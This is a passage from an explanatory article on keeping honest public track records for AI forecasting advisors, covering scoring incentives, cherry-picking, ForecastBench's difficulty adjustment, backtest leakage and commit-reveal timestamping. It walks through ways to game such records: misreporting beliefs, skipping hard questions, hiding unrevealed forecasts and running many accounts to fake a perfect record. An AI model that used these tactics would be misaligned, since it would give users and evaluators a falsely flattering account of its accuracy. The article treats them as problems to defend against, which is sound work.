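The lottery is inefficient because each point is weak evidence of skill. If a perfect forecaster competes against 99 who are always completely wrong, it has a 2% chance of winning each point, while each of the others has just under 1%. Over 300 questions, about as many as in FutureEval's spring 2026 tournament, the perfect forecaster would win six points on average. On average, about three of the others would win seven or more.

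The softer rule, known as multiplicative weights, picks the winner in a single random draw at the end. Each forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to e^(ηS), where S is its total score and η determines how strongly the draw favours high scores. When η is small, one answer changes the chance of winning almost in proportion to that answer's score, so forecasters have little reason to misreport. Frongillo and colleagues proved that any forecast more than 4η from the forecaster's belief is a losing strategy.

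The table assumes an η of 0.0025, which keeps forecasts within one percentage point of beliefs. But an advisor that beat a rival by ten points over 300 questions, a considerable lead, would be only 2.5% more likely to win than that rival. Raising η to 0.1 would make it 2.7 times as likely, but the guarantee would allow forecasts to differ from beliefs by up to 40 percentage points. In a contest of ordinary length, the organiser has to choose between a strong guarantee of honesty and a good chance of picking the best forecaster.

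*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) later proved that the softer rule can also handle questions linked in limited groups, such as elections within the same state. The number of questions needed grows with the square of the group size, so groups of five need 25 times as many. If all the questions share one outcome, they amount to a single question, and no method can reliably find the best forecaster.

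*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) adapts the lottery to a record used to choose an advisor again after every question. Each time, the method redraws the lotteries for all past questions, so an early lucky draw gives no lasting advantage. Honesty is exactly optimal even for advisors that plan ahead, provided they believe the questions are independent.

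The larger problem for a public record is that a prize lottery doesn't control which advisor customers choose. If the page also shows the scores, customers can pick the advisor with the highest one, which again rewards gambling.

### Simpler remedies

A record keeper could publish each score with an uncertainty band and no rank. Readers could then see when the gap between two advisors is small enough to be luck, and advisors would gain less from coming first. The record would often not show clearly which advisor is best, and some readers would sort the scores anyway. The bands can also mislead, because the usual calculation treats questions as independent. If hundreds of questions depended on one election, an advisor that bet correctly on it would appear to have hundreds of separate successes and would get a narrow band.

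Grouping advisors into tiers works better against small exaggerations. If everyone within 0.1 of the best score joined the top tier, an honest forecaster in the example of the ten forecasters would be guaranteed a place there, while one who reported 100% would have only a 70% chance. However, the record would no longer distinguish between advisors within a tier, and advisors just below the boundary would have reason to gamble, while those just above it would have reason to hedge. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, had a boundary like this when it gave its top 2% the title of superforecaster.

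To discourage bets on a single event, the keeper could cap the total weight of linked questions. If 40 questions depend on one election, they could together count as much as one question, so a correct bet on the election would earn no more than a correct bet on any other single question. This discards useful information, because the 40 answers may also show how well an advisor understands the consequences of each result. The keeper also has to identify the links in advance, and some are impossible to foresee. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably affected almost every question about the real world.

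They also suggest testing forecasters over several periods, with no overlap in forecast dates or outcomes. An advisor that bets everything on one evenly balanced event in each period has a one in eight chance of being right three times in a row. For a live record, this testing could take years, and the operator may have replaced the advisor by then.

Monroe and colleagues recommend showing less on the leaderboard while a contest is running, since advisors without access to their current standing have less reason to hedge or gamble. But customers would then have to choose an advisor without the latest results.

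## Which questions count: cherry-picking, coverage and difficulty

An operator can improve an advisor's record by publishing only its easy forecasts. Suppose two advisors know the true probabilities for the same 100 questions. On 50 of the questions the likelier answer has a 95% chance of being right, and on the other 50 it has a 60% chance. The expected Brier score is 0.0475 on an easy question (0.95 × 0.05) and 0.24 on a hard one (0.6 × 0.4). If one advisor answers everything and the other skips the hard half, the first averages about 0.144 and the second averages 0.0475, which makes the second look about three times as accurate.

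An operator needs no special knowledge to skip hard questions, because it can identify them from the advisor's own forecasts. It can withhold every forecast between 30% and 70%.

Scores vary far more between questions than between forecasters. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), which compares seven language models, attributes 85.2% of the variance in their individual Brier scores to the question and only 0.5% to the model. The differences between questions cancel out if all the models answer the same ones, but otherwise a slightly easier mix can outweigh a real difference in skill.

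### Fixed question sets and minimum coverage

The simplest defence against cherry-picking is a fixed question set. Every advisor must answer every question, and the record shows the plain average of the scores, so no advisor gains by skipping questions. But the set soon goes out of date. A model released in 2026 may have learned the outcomes of 2024's questions during training, so newer models need new questions, and their averages are no longer directly comparable with older ones.

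Honest advisors miss questions too. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the company's own bots answered an average of 307 of the 327 questions in the spring 2026 tournament, and lists outages and badly formatted responses among the causes. Disqualifying every incomplete entry would exclude many good ones, so keepers usually require a minimum coverage, the share of the set questions that an advisor has to answer. The table shows the best average a cherry-picker could expect in the example above.

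| Minimum coverage | Hard questions skipped | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.144 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.139 |
| 75% | 25 | 0.112 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.0475 |

A 95% rule removes most of the advantage. The remaining 0.005 would matter only between close rivals.

A percentage requirement offers little protection if the set of questions is small. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* observes that the top scorers on a single question are invariably overconfident forecasters who got lucky. Some researchers therefore also require a minimum number of questions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which looks for signs of skill in forecasters' written reasoning, uses a minimum of ten for some of its comparisons. That is low for a public record, because on ten questions like the hard ones above, luck alone typically moves the average by about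 0.03.

Coverage can also apply to time. Some questions stay open for weeks, and an advisor that waits until the answer is nearly obvious has an easier task than one that commits on the first day. To account for this, Metaculus has calculated the share of a question's life for which each forecaster was active, weighting some days more than others, and used the result to work out prizes. In its example, a forecaster who misses the first of four days has 75% coverage.

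### Filling in missing answers

Instead of excluding an advisor with gaps, a keeper can fill them in. The choice of filler determines whether skipping pays.

One option is to treat every missing answer as a forecast of 50%, which always gets a Brier score of 0.25. The cherry-picker's average in the example then rises from 0.0475 to 0.149, slightly worse than the 0.144 of the advisor that answered everything. This rule is hard to exploit because skipping a question gets the same score as answering 50%.

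Filling gaps with the market price is more generous. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the benchmark's original rules, which filled missing answers with 50% on questions generated from datasets, but with the current crowd forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. They acknowledged that some people might call this too generous, but they didn't want forecasters to gain an advantage just by collecting prices from the platforms' websites. However, the rule gave a blank answer the same score as the market's forecast, and most systems do worse than the market. Dominus reports that, as of August 2026, ForecastBench had changed the rule to fill all gaps with 50% and required 95% coverage.

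A third option is to fill in missing scores with the typical score of the other forecasters. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a government-funded tournament that scored forecasts daily. If someone joined a question late, the organisers gave them the median score for each day they had missed. A forecaster who expected to do worse than the median could therefore gain by waiting.

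### Peer scores

Peer scores take a different approach and compare each forecast with other forecasts on the same question. An easy question earns little credit because everyone gets it right. On Metaculus, the peer score for a yes-or-no question is:

100 × (ln p − average of ln p for the other forecasters)

Here p is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose the commuter's advisor puts the chance of a train strike at 80%, while two rivals put it at 60% and 40%. If the drivers strike, the advisor scores about +49, and if they don't, it scores about −90. All forecasters' scores on a question add up to zero. Metaculus chose this method partly so that people with limited time could answer different questions and still be compared.

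In the 100-question example, a cherry-picker competing against equally skilled rivals would average a peer score of zero, the same as if it had answered everything. But it could still raise its score by choosing questions that its rivals forecast poorly. If the true chance is 95% and the only rival has left up an old forecast of 50%, an advisor that forecasts 95% can expect about 49 points. By comparison, the top ten bots in the spring 2026 tournament averaged between 13 and 19 points per question.

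Peer scores from different contests are hard to compare because the opponents differ. On Metaculus's main site, the community's combined forecast averages 14.8 points, enough for the top ten on the long-term leaderboards. Metaculus points out that a bot with 14.8 points in a tournament against other bots hasn't necessarily forecast as well as the community.

The keeper also has to decide whether to sum or average peer scores. Averages favour specialists and lucky newcomers. Metaculus ranks its bots by the sum, so even a modest number of unanswered questions can lower a bot's rank. Preseen's second bot had an average of 18.26, slightly above its first bot's, but came fifth instead of second because it had answered about 60 fewer questions. But summing treats each missing answer as a zero, so an advisor can still gain by skipping questions on which it expects to do worse than average.

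Academic studies often use a similar method with Brier scores. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the average score on each question and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. Because of this division, a tiny advantage on a question where forecasters nearly agree can count as much as a large one on a question where they differ widely.

### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

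ForecastBench originally ranked forecasters by their plain Brier scores, which worked while everyone answered the same questions. As newer models joined, this broke down. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, introduced an adjusted score, for which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

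If the keeper knew the true difficulties in the opening example, the cherry-picker's score would be 0.0475 − 0.0475 + 0.144 = 0.144, the same as the other advisor's.

The keeper has to estimate how difficult each question is. Each round of ForecastBench has 250 market questions, which come from prediction platforms, and 250 dataset questions, which come from databases. The main leaderboard estimates a market question's difficulty as the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the price was 10% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.81, so an advisor that said 20% and scored 0.64 gets credit for being less wrong than the market. If the event didn't happen, the difficulty is 0.01.

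This makes the adjusted score on market questions equivalent to edge over the market. Vaticinus Research (2026) shows in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* that ranking advisors by edge or by Brier score gives the same order when they all answer the same questions, because the market's score is the same for everyone. The rankings can differ only when advisors answer different questions.

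Dataset questions have no market price. ForecastBench estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each Brier score as the sum of three parts:

Brier score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + error

A computer finds the effects that best fit all the scores at once. Forecasters who answered none of the same questions can then be compared through others. If advisor B scores 0.02 worse than A on the questions they share, and C scores 0.03 better than B on a later set they share, C comes out 0.01 better than A.

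That conclusion assumes that B stayed equally good throughout. Language models tend to forecast worse as their training data ages. If B had declined, the later questions would look harder than they were, and C would get too much credit. To limit this, ForecastBench excludes a model from its difficulty estimates once more than a year has passed since the end of its training data. Metaculus's model leaderboard similarly counts only forecasts made within a year of a model's first forecast.

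The formula also assumes that a hard question is equally hard for every advisor. Suppose an advisor beats its rivals by 0.02 on economic questions and loses to them by 0.02 on questions about wars. If it answers equal numbers of both, its overall advantage is zero. If it skips the questions about wars, it has an advantage of 0.02 even after the adjustment, because the formula doesn't account for those questions being harder for it than for its rivals. A coverage rule is therefore still needed alongside the difficulty adjustment.

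### How well the adjustment works

The institute tested its method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. According to Dominus, its methodology paper reports these rank correlations between each method's ranking and the true one, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Ranking method | Correlation with true ranking |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
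| Improvement over a reference forecast | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

This is good evidence that some adjustment is better than none. But the institute designed both the method and the simulation, and a correlation across a whole leaderboard doesn't measure how often the top two are in the right order.

Dominus ran a separate check on 423,396 real forecasts and found that the adjustment for market questions overcorrects. When the market's Brier score rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by about two thirds of a unit. Subtracting the full market score therefore gives forecasters too much credit on questions that are hard for the market. The average forecaster's result relative to the market was 0.035 better on the most uncertain questions than on the most certain ones, and the difference was 0.013 among the 90 strongest entries.

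An operator that could choose freely would therefore skip the easy questions and answer the uncertain ones, the opposite of ordinary cherry-picking. ForecastBench's other rules discourage this. An advisor can skip at most 5% of the questions, and each skipped question is filled in with a forecast of 50%, which scores terribly when the market is rightly almost certain.

ForecastBench also waits 50 days before adding new entries to its main leaderboard, because early rankings are unstable. Even after 50 days, Dominus notes, only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter on market questions stay there. A preliminary leaderboard publishes results for dataset questions after about ten days. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on it, but by mid-April three of them had dropped below, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.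 A company that quoted its March position could therefore have been accurate at the time but out of date within weeks.

### The dispute over the 2024 human forecasts

ForecastBench's superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024. AI systems entering in 2026 answer different questions, so the claim that they match the superforecasters depends on how the benchmark adjusts for question difficulty.

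On dataset questions, the comparison relies on a chain of older models. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, the best AI system when they introduced the method, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters. If a chain had three links, each with a standard error of 0.01, the result would have a standard error of about 0.017, nearly as large as the 0.02 gap they reported between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. On market questions, the comparison assumes that markets were as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. If markets have improved, the newer AI systems face a harder test than the humans did.

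The Forecasting Research Institute argues that the evidence supports parity despite these limits. In its July 2026 results, tests for a difference from the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for xAI's and Google DeepMind's entries. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events. The institute added that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. However, high p-values can't prove parity, since they also occur when there is too little data to detect a difference.

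Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, and they count for as much in the overall score as 521 results on dataset questions. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 on those 57 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.035). Cassi beat it by 0.022 on a different set of market questions (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.040).

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, has several objections to the human side of the comparison:

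- The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams did better than individuals.
- They had to answer many questions in little time, with an average of about eight people per question. The company normally assigns at least 16.
- Developers now know what the dataset questions look like and can tune their systems to them, which the superforecasters couldn't do in 2024.

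These objections are reasonable regardless of Good Judgment's commercial interest. However, the comparison also favours the humans. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that it compares a single AI system with the median of a group of superforecasters, and a group's median is usually more accurate than most of its members. This matters less for entries such as Cassi's, which combine several models.

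Metaculus avoids the problem of old forecasts by recruiting its Pros afresh each season. In spring 2026, it randomly chose about a third of the bots' questions for the Pros, who could see one another's forecasts and discuss them. It then picked the ten bots for the comparison by their results on the other two thirds, so that a bot couldn't be selected for lucky answers to the questions used in the comparison. The drawback is the small number of questions. The Pros led by 1.25 points in spring on 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.37-point deficit to a 4.87-point lead.

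The Pros' lead in summer 2026 was smaller still, at 0.26 points. Metaculus used new human forecasts, shared questions and discussion among the experts, and it still found near-parity. ForecastBench's similar result is therefore probably not due mainly to its old baseline.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. No result seems to have appeared by early December. Alexander had recently spoken to people at the institute and was still citing the July result on 19 November. Good Judgment argues that the result of another one-off round would also go out of date. It would prefer a continuing contest in which people and AI systems both update their forecasts.

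### Why the published human score fell

The superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 on 9 April 2026 to 75.6 on 10 August, although nobody had changed their forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to the last term in the adjustment formula, the average difficulty. ForecastBench adds it back before converting the result into the Brier Index, its percentage scale:

- In April, the superforecasters' score relative to the market was −0.0173 and the average difficulty was about 0.056. The sum is 0.039, which converts to an index of 80.3.
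- In August, their relative score was still −0.0173, but the average difficulty had risen to 0.077. The sum is 0.060, which converts to 75.6.

The average difficulty rose because the market did worse on the questions resolved in between. This doesn't change the rankings on a given day, since ForecastBench adds the same amount to everyone's score. Cassi's system, at 76.6, was ahead of the superforecasters in August because of its own results. But anyone who compared that score with the superforecasters' 80.3 from April would wrongly conclude that the superforecasters still had a clear lead. Record keepers can prevent this mistake by holding the average constant or by publishing scores relative to the market, as Dominus recommends.

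### Who writes the questions

All of these methods take the pool of questions as given, so whoever controls the pool can still influence the result. The risk is greatest when a forecaster chooses the questions for its own record. In Good Judgment's comparison with Polymarket on 16 Senate races, the two favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where Good Judgment gave the winner 52% and Polymarket gave him 43%. Leaving out Iowa would shrink Good Judgment's lead from 0.015 to about 0.010. Good Judgment would still win, but a forecaster that picks the races after seeing the results could easily turn a narrow defeat into a win.

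A safer method is to declare a pool of questions in advance and draw from it at random. ForecastBench originally drew an equal number of questions from each of nine sources and spread them across topics, so that developers couldn't specialise in one type. Developers received the questions only 24 hours before the deadline.

Random sampling doesn't help if interested parties can add questions to the pool. Manifold, one of ForecastBench's sources, lets its users write their own questions. An operator could post questions there on subjects its advisor knows unusually well, although ForecastBench favours heavily traded questions, which makes this harder. Drawing equally from sources of different sizes also gives questions from the smaller sources far more influence. At launch the pool contained 915 questions from Polymarket and only 18 from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, so any single RAND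 question was much more likely to be chosen.

Choosing questions to get a balanced mix can penalise good forecasters. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests AI systems on simulated worlds, where researchers can measure an event's true probability. Suppose a type of event happens 20% of the time on average, but the question writer picks cases so that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A forecaster who knows this average and says 20% each time will have an expected Brier score 0.173 worse than the best possible, while one who knows nothing and says 50% will be only 0.083 worse. Correcting for this barely changed the ranking of the 24 models in the study, but the distortion could matter more if some advisors knew how the writer had picked the questions.

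The keeper can also remove questions. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament. Annulling a question is often the only fair response to unclear wording, but a keeper who does so after seeing the forecasts can help a favoured advisor. In an earlier post on comparing track records, Metaculus recommended committing to all scoring and analysis methods before collecting any data, because afterwards one can usually find a method that gives the preferred result. The same reasoning applies to the rules for annulment.

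### Whether the questions resemble what users ask

Record keepers prefer questions with clear answers that arrive soon. Good Judgment notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly short-term ones and dataset questions. It adds that even some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered with little more than a sports database. Paleka and colleagues warn that generating questions from news articles, as some researchers do, introduces another bias, because the events that reach the news aren't a fair sample of what might have happened.

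Many of ForecastBench's market questions are also nearly settled when they are asked. Dominus found that about half had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. The commuter is unlikely to pay for advice on whether the trains will run when everybody already knows. She cares about the uncertain days, which are a minority of this kind of record.

The form of the questions matters too. ForecastBench has asked only yes-or-no questions, although the institute planned to add questions about quantities in autumn 2026. FutureEval is more varied, with 31% numeric and 13% multiple-choice questions in spring. Neither benchmark's questions resemble a request for advice such as "should I take the job?", and AI systems have been weaker on the conditional questions that come closest to one. Skill in one subject also may not carry over to another. In summer 2026, Alexander notes, the top human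 and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, but AI solved one in November.

A keeper could deal with some of this by publishing separate scores for each type of question. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) sorts questions by how uncertain the combined forecast was and by how much the AI systems disagreed. The sorting doesn't use the outcomes, so a surprising result can't move a question into a harder group. The commuter could then look up how an advisor did on uncertain questions about transport.

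But separate scores bring back a form of cherry-picking. If 20 equally skilled advisors are scored in 20 categories, each will lead one category on average by luck, and operators can advertise only the categories their advisors lead. Luck affects who leads more when categories are smaller. To limit cherry-picking, a keeper should fix the categories in advance and show all of an advisor's results together.

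## Fixing the answer before the outcome is known

A keeper who wants a long record quickly can ask an advisor about events that have already happened, a method known as backtesting. The advisor answers as if the date were, say, January 2025, and the keeper can score thousands of answers the same afternoon. The scores mean little if the advisor has information from after that date, a problem researchers call leakage.

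### How the answer gets in

Backtests use questions that have already resolved, and an advisor can sometimes deduce the answer from that fact. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. With the information that the backtest is being run in 2025, an advisor can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can have resolved by 2025 only if the answer is yes.

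At least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early like this. In a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for an advisor that knew they had resolved by August 2024. If an advisor would otherwise average a Brier score of 0.16, answering a tenth of the questions perfectly would improve its average to 0.144. That improvement of 0.016 is nearly as large as the 0.02 gap that once separated GPT-4.5 from superforecasters.

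Questions written afterwards from news reports can be worse, because the question itself can give away the answer. One was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would ask unless one had been found there. Even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the same dataset. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the record keeper could by now have confirmed either a yes or a no.

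Search tools can also leak the outcome. Many advisors search the web, so a backtest has to hide pages published after the forecast date. Search engines filter by date unreliably, because site owners update old pages without changing the date, and because comments and sidebars show current news. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo with results limited to January to September 2024. They got a page dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October.

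Even correctly dated pages can leak information about later events, because today's search engine selects which ones to show. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody knows how often such leaks change a forecast.

Limiting advisors to a frozen copy of the internet solves much of the problem of answers leaking through search. Epoch AI describes BTF-3, a benchmark in which FutureSearch has advisors research 1,907 resolved questions using only a saved snapshot. But a snapshot can't remove what a model learned in training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "parametric leakage" and uses "feature leakage" for leaks through the material an advisor receives.

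Record keepers usually guard against leakage by asking only about events after the model's training cutoff, when its training data supposedly ends. Developers publish these dates as a guide for users, but some models can answer questions about later events. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and normally showed no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues wrote in its instructions that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of the meeting. They couldn't confirm that this was leakage, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit and the model may have guessed. It is safer to ask only about events after the model's release, provided the operator doesn't later add news to its instructions.

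### Estimating leakage and adjusting for it

The usual test for memorised answers compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found that models can fail this test without having memorised any answers. They scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised the outcomes. Four still did better on the earlier half of their questions than on the later half, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier scale after allowing for the crowd's forecasts. A model's training data legitimately gives it more information about the months around its cutoff, and that information then becomes outdated.

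Zhang and Stadie also proved that backtest scores alone can't separate leakage from this effect, however many questions the keeper adds. If a model averages 0.10 on events before its cutoff, its average without leakage could be anything from 0.10 to 1. The keeper needs outside evidence, and Zhang and Stadie propose two kinds.

Knowing the exact cutoff date helps detect leakage. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden worsening there indicates leakage. It also helps to have a control model that can't have memorised any of the outcomes but whose knowledge becomes outdated in the same way. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens from 0.12 before its cutoff to 0.18 after it, while the control's worsens from 0.17 to 0.19 on the same questions. The control worsened by 0.02 without leakage, so the other 0.04 of the tested model's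 change is probably due to leakage. Adding that 0.04 to the tested model's score on the earlier questions gives an adjusted score of 0.16.

A vague memory is enough to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie model leakage as moving a forecast some fraction w of the way from the honest probability to the outcome:

leaked Brier score = (1 − w)² × honest Brier score

If an honest forecast gives an event a 60% chance and the event happens, the penalty is 0.16. If a memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the penalty falls by three quarters, to 0.04.

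To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on news-style documents that were identical except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One document about a question improved the informed copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the other's, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

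The cutoff method found the planted leakage at the right date but estimated it at 0.052, when the true average was 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the informed copy learned to lean towards "no". This made its later forecasts worse and the change at the cutoff look bigger. An adjustment based on that estimate would have penalized the model too much.

Zhang and Stadie found one sign of leakage among current models. GPT-5.5's advantage over live forecasts from related models dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124), though only 60 questions predated the cutoff. A comparison with other companies' models showed a smaller drop of 0.034, which was not statistically significant.

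Five other models that looked suspicious on the usual test showed no significant leakage against a well-matched control. But these comparisons could reliably detect only leakage of about 0.05 to 0.10 or more, and much smaller differences determine leaderboard rank. The estimates also depend on the control. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control instead of GPT-5, their leakage estimate for one model rose to 0.055. These methods are useful for auditing an old benchmark but too imprecise to rank models with similar scores.

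### Live questions

The simplest remedy is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI considers ForecastBench free of training contamination for this reason, and Xu and colleagues call for more live evaluation. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. Each model searched the web and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss before kick-off, when the result could not yet be in its training data or online.

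Live testing is slow. The World Cup took more than five weeks to produce 104 questions about a single sport, and a model released the day after the final would have to be tested on another competition. Forecasting is also easier closer to the outcome. Comparing each answer with the market price at the same moment helps, since the price also reflects the latest news.

A live record also requires that each answer be given before the outcome is known. An operator could run its advisor afterward and backdate the file, so outsiders need proof of the date that the operator can't forge.

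### Commit-reveal in Foresight Arena

Publishing every forecast immediately would prove its date but let rivals copy it. Commit-reveal prevents this copying by publishing a hash of the forecast first and the forecast itself later. A hash is a short string calculated from data. Changing one digit of the data changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash.

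Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use this method in Foresight Arena, where contracts (programs stored on a blockchain) enforce the rules:

1. A contract opens a round of about seven yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, with one deadline for committing and another for revealing.
2. The advisor lists its probabilities in hundredths of a percentage point, so 80% becomes 8,000.
3. Its software picks a salt, which is a secret random number 32 bytes long.
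4. The software hashes the round number, the probabilities and the salt together, and submits only the hash before the first deadline.
5. After that deadline, the curator, which runs the rounds, records Polymarket's prices for comparison.
6. The advisor reveals its probabilities and salt. The contract hashes them again and accepts them only if the result matches the stored hash.
7. After the second deadline, anyone can make the contract read the outcomes from the separate contract that pays out Polymarket's bets.
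8. The contract calculates the advisor's Brier score and its edge over the market, leaving out unresolved questions, and stores both on the public ledger.

The salt keeps the forecast secret by creating far too many combinations for a rival to try. Without it, a rival could hash all 10,001 possible answers to a single question in well under a second and see which one matched.

However, the published formula doesn't include the advisor's address in the hash, so a rival could copy an advisor's hash and submit it before the deadline without knowing what it contains. Once the first advisor revealed its forecasts and salt, the rival could submit the same ones and get the same score. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe no rule against duplicate hashes. Adding the address to the hashed data would fix this, because a copied hash would then fail the check in step 6.

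Settling the outcomes isn't fully automatic either. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call this step "trustless", but their contract can only read what Polymarket has decided. Polymarket allows two hours for challenges to a proposed outcome and holds a vote if the dispute continues.

### Simpler ways to prove a date

Many records can rely on a trusted third party, rather than a blockchain, to receive the forecasts and store the time. Readers then only have to believe that the third party is honest and competent. Metaculus does this for its tournaments. Its *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* reports more than 3.2 million predictions over 12 years, so the company would risk a long-standing reputation by backdating one bot's answers. This method is weaker when the record keeper has a stake in the result, as Good Judgment did when it compared its own Senate forecasts with Polymarket's prices.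 A company in that position could send a hash of its forecasts to a journalist or a competitor before election day.

An append-only log requires less trust in its keeper. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old forecast changes every later hash. The keeper could still rebuild the whole log or show different versions to different readers. To detect this, outsiders need to save the latest hash from time to time and compare their copies. Publishing one hash a day somewhere the keeper doesn't control would cover thousands of forecasts.

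A public blockchain is a log of this kind kept by many independent computers, so it makes the most sense when participants don't trust any single party to keep the log. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate blockchain fees of only $0.001 to $0.004 per advisor per round, which the project's own server can pay. But if that server failed just before a deadline, an advisor that relied on it could miss the round.

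### Whether forecasts can be falsified or selectively reported

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov claim that a record "cannot be falsified or selectively reported", which is half right for a single address. An advisor can't change a forecast after committing to it, but it may be able to hide one by never revealing it. Their paper doesn't say what happens to an unrevealed commitment and describes no penalty.

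If the deadline for revealing forecasts falls before the outcomes are known, hiding a forecast helps the advisor only when later news has made it look bad. If some events are decided before the deadline, the advisor can check its results before choosing what to reveal. Suppose each round covers seven unrelated events and the advisor correctly gives each an 80% chance. Its average Brier score over all rounds is 0.16. If it reveals only the rounds in which at most one event failed to happen, which is 58% of them, its average improves to about 0.095.

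If the keeper counted each hidden answer as a forecast of 50%, an advisor could still gain by hiding any round that scored worse than 0.25, which in the example means every round in which three or more events failed to happen. The 50% rule works only when an advisor skips a question before knowing the outcome. To remove the incentive to hide answers, the keeper would have to give them the worst possible score of 1, which is harsh on an honest advisor whose server crashed. The keeper could instead encrypt forecasts so that they open automatically at the deadline, whether or not the advisor wants to reveal them. At a minimum, the page should show how many commitments each advisor left unrevealed, which anyone can count from the ledger.

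The curator also has some control. It chooses which markets appear in a round, records the market prices, and publishes advisors' overall results in a separate reputation registry. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov stress that the curator is a contract, not a person, but Polymarket's prices reach it through a transaction, so somebody's software has to supply them.

A wrong price can make every advisor in the round look better against the market. If the true chance of an event is 60% and the curator records a price of 55%, the market's expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0025. But if the curator could enter the price after the event happened, recording 55% instead of 60% would worsen the market's score from 0.16 to about 0.20. That would add 0.04 to every advisor's edge on that question, more than the 0.01 to 0.03 that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect from good advisors. Anyone who saved Polymarket's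 price history could spot the error.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write in their paper's introduction that all their numerical results come from data on the blockchain, but the leaderboard is simulated, which shows why someone has to check. They promise live results in a later version, but none seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The system may well be running, since they list contracts on Polygon's main network.

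### What a timestamp leaves open

A timestamp proves that a forecast existed by a certain time, but it doesn't show how many other forecasts the same operator made. Seven yes-or-no questions have 128 possible combinations of answers. An operator with 128 addresses could commit a different combination from each, forecasting 0% or 100% on every question, and exactly one address would finish the round with a perfect Brier score of 0. At Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's prices, the fees would total 13 to 51 cents. The project's server accepts only one commitment per address per round, but that doesn't limit how many addresses an operator can use.

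Every date on the winning address would be genuine. The other 127 commitments would also stay on the ledger, but nothing there would show that they came from the same operator. If the operator never revealed them, nobody could read the predictions in them.

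## Many entries, one published result

An operator that covers every possible sequence of answers, like the one with 128 addresses, can drop accounts as they get answers wrong. For ten yes-or-no questions, it would start with 1,024 accounts. Half would answer yes to the first question and half no. The operator would then drop the half that were wrong, split the rest on the second question, and repeat. After ten questions, one account would be left with a perfect record that required no skill.

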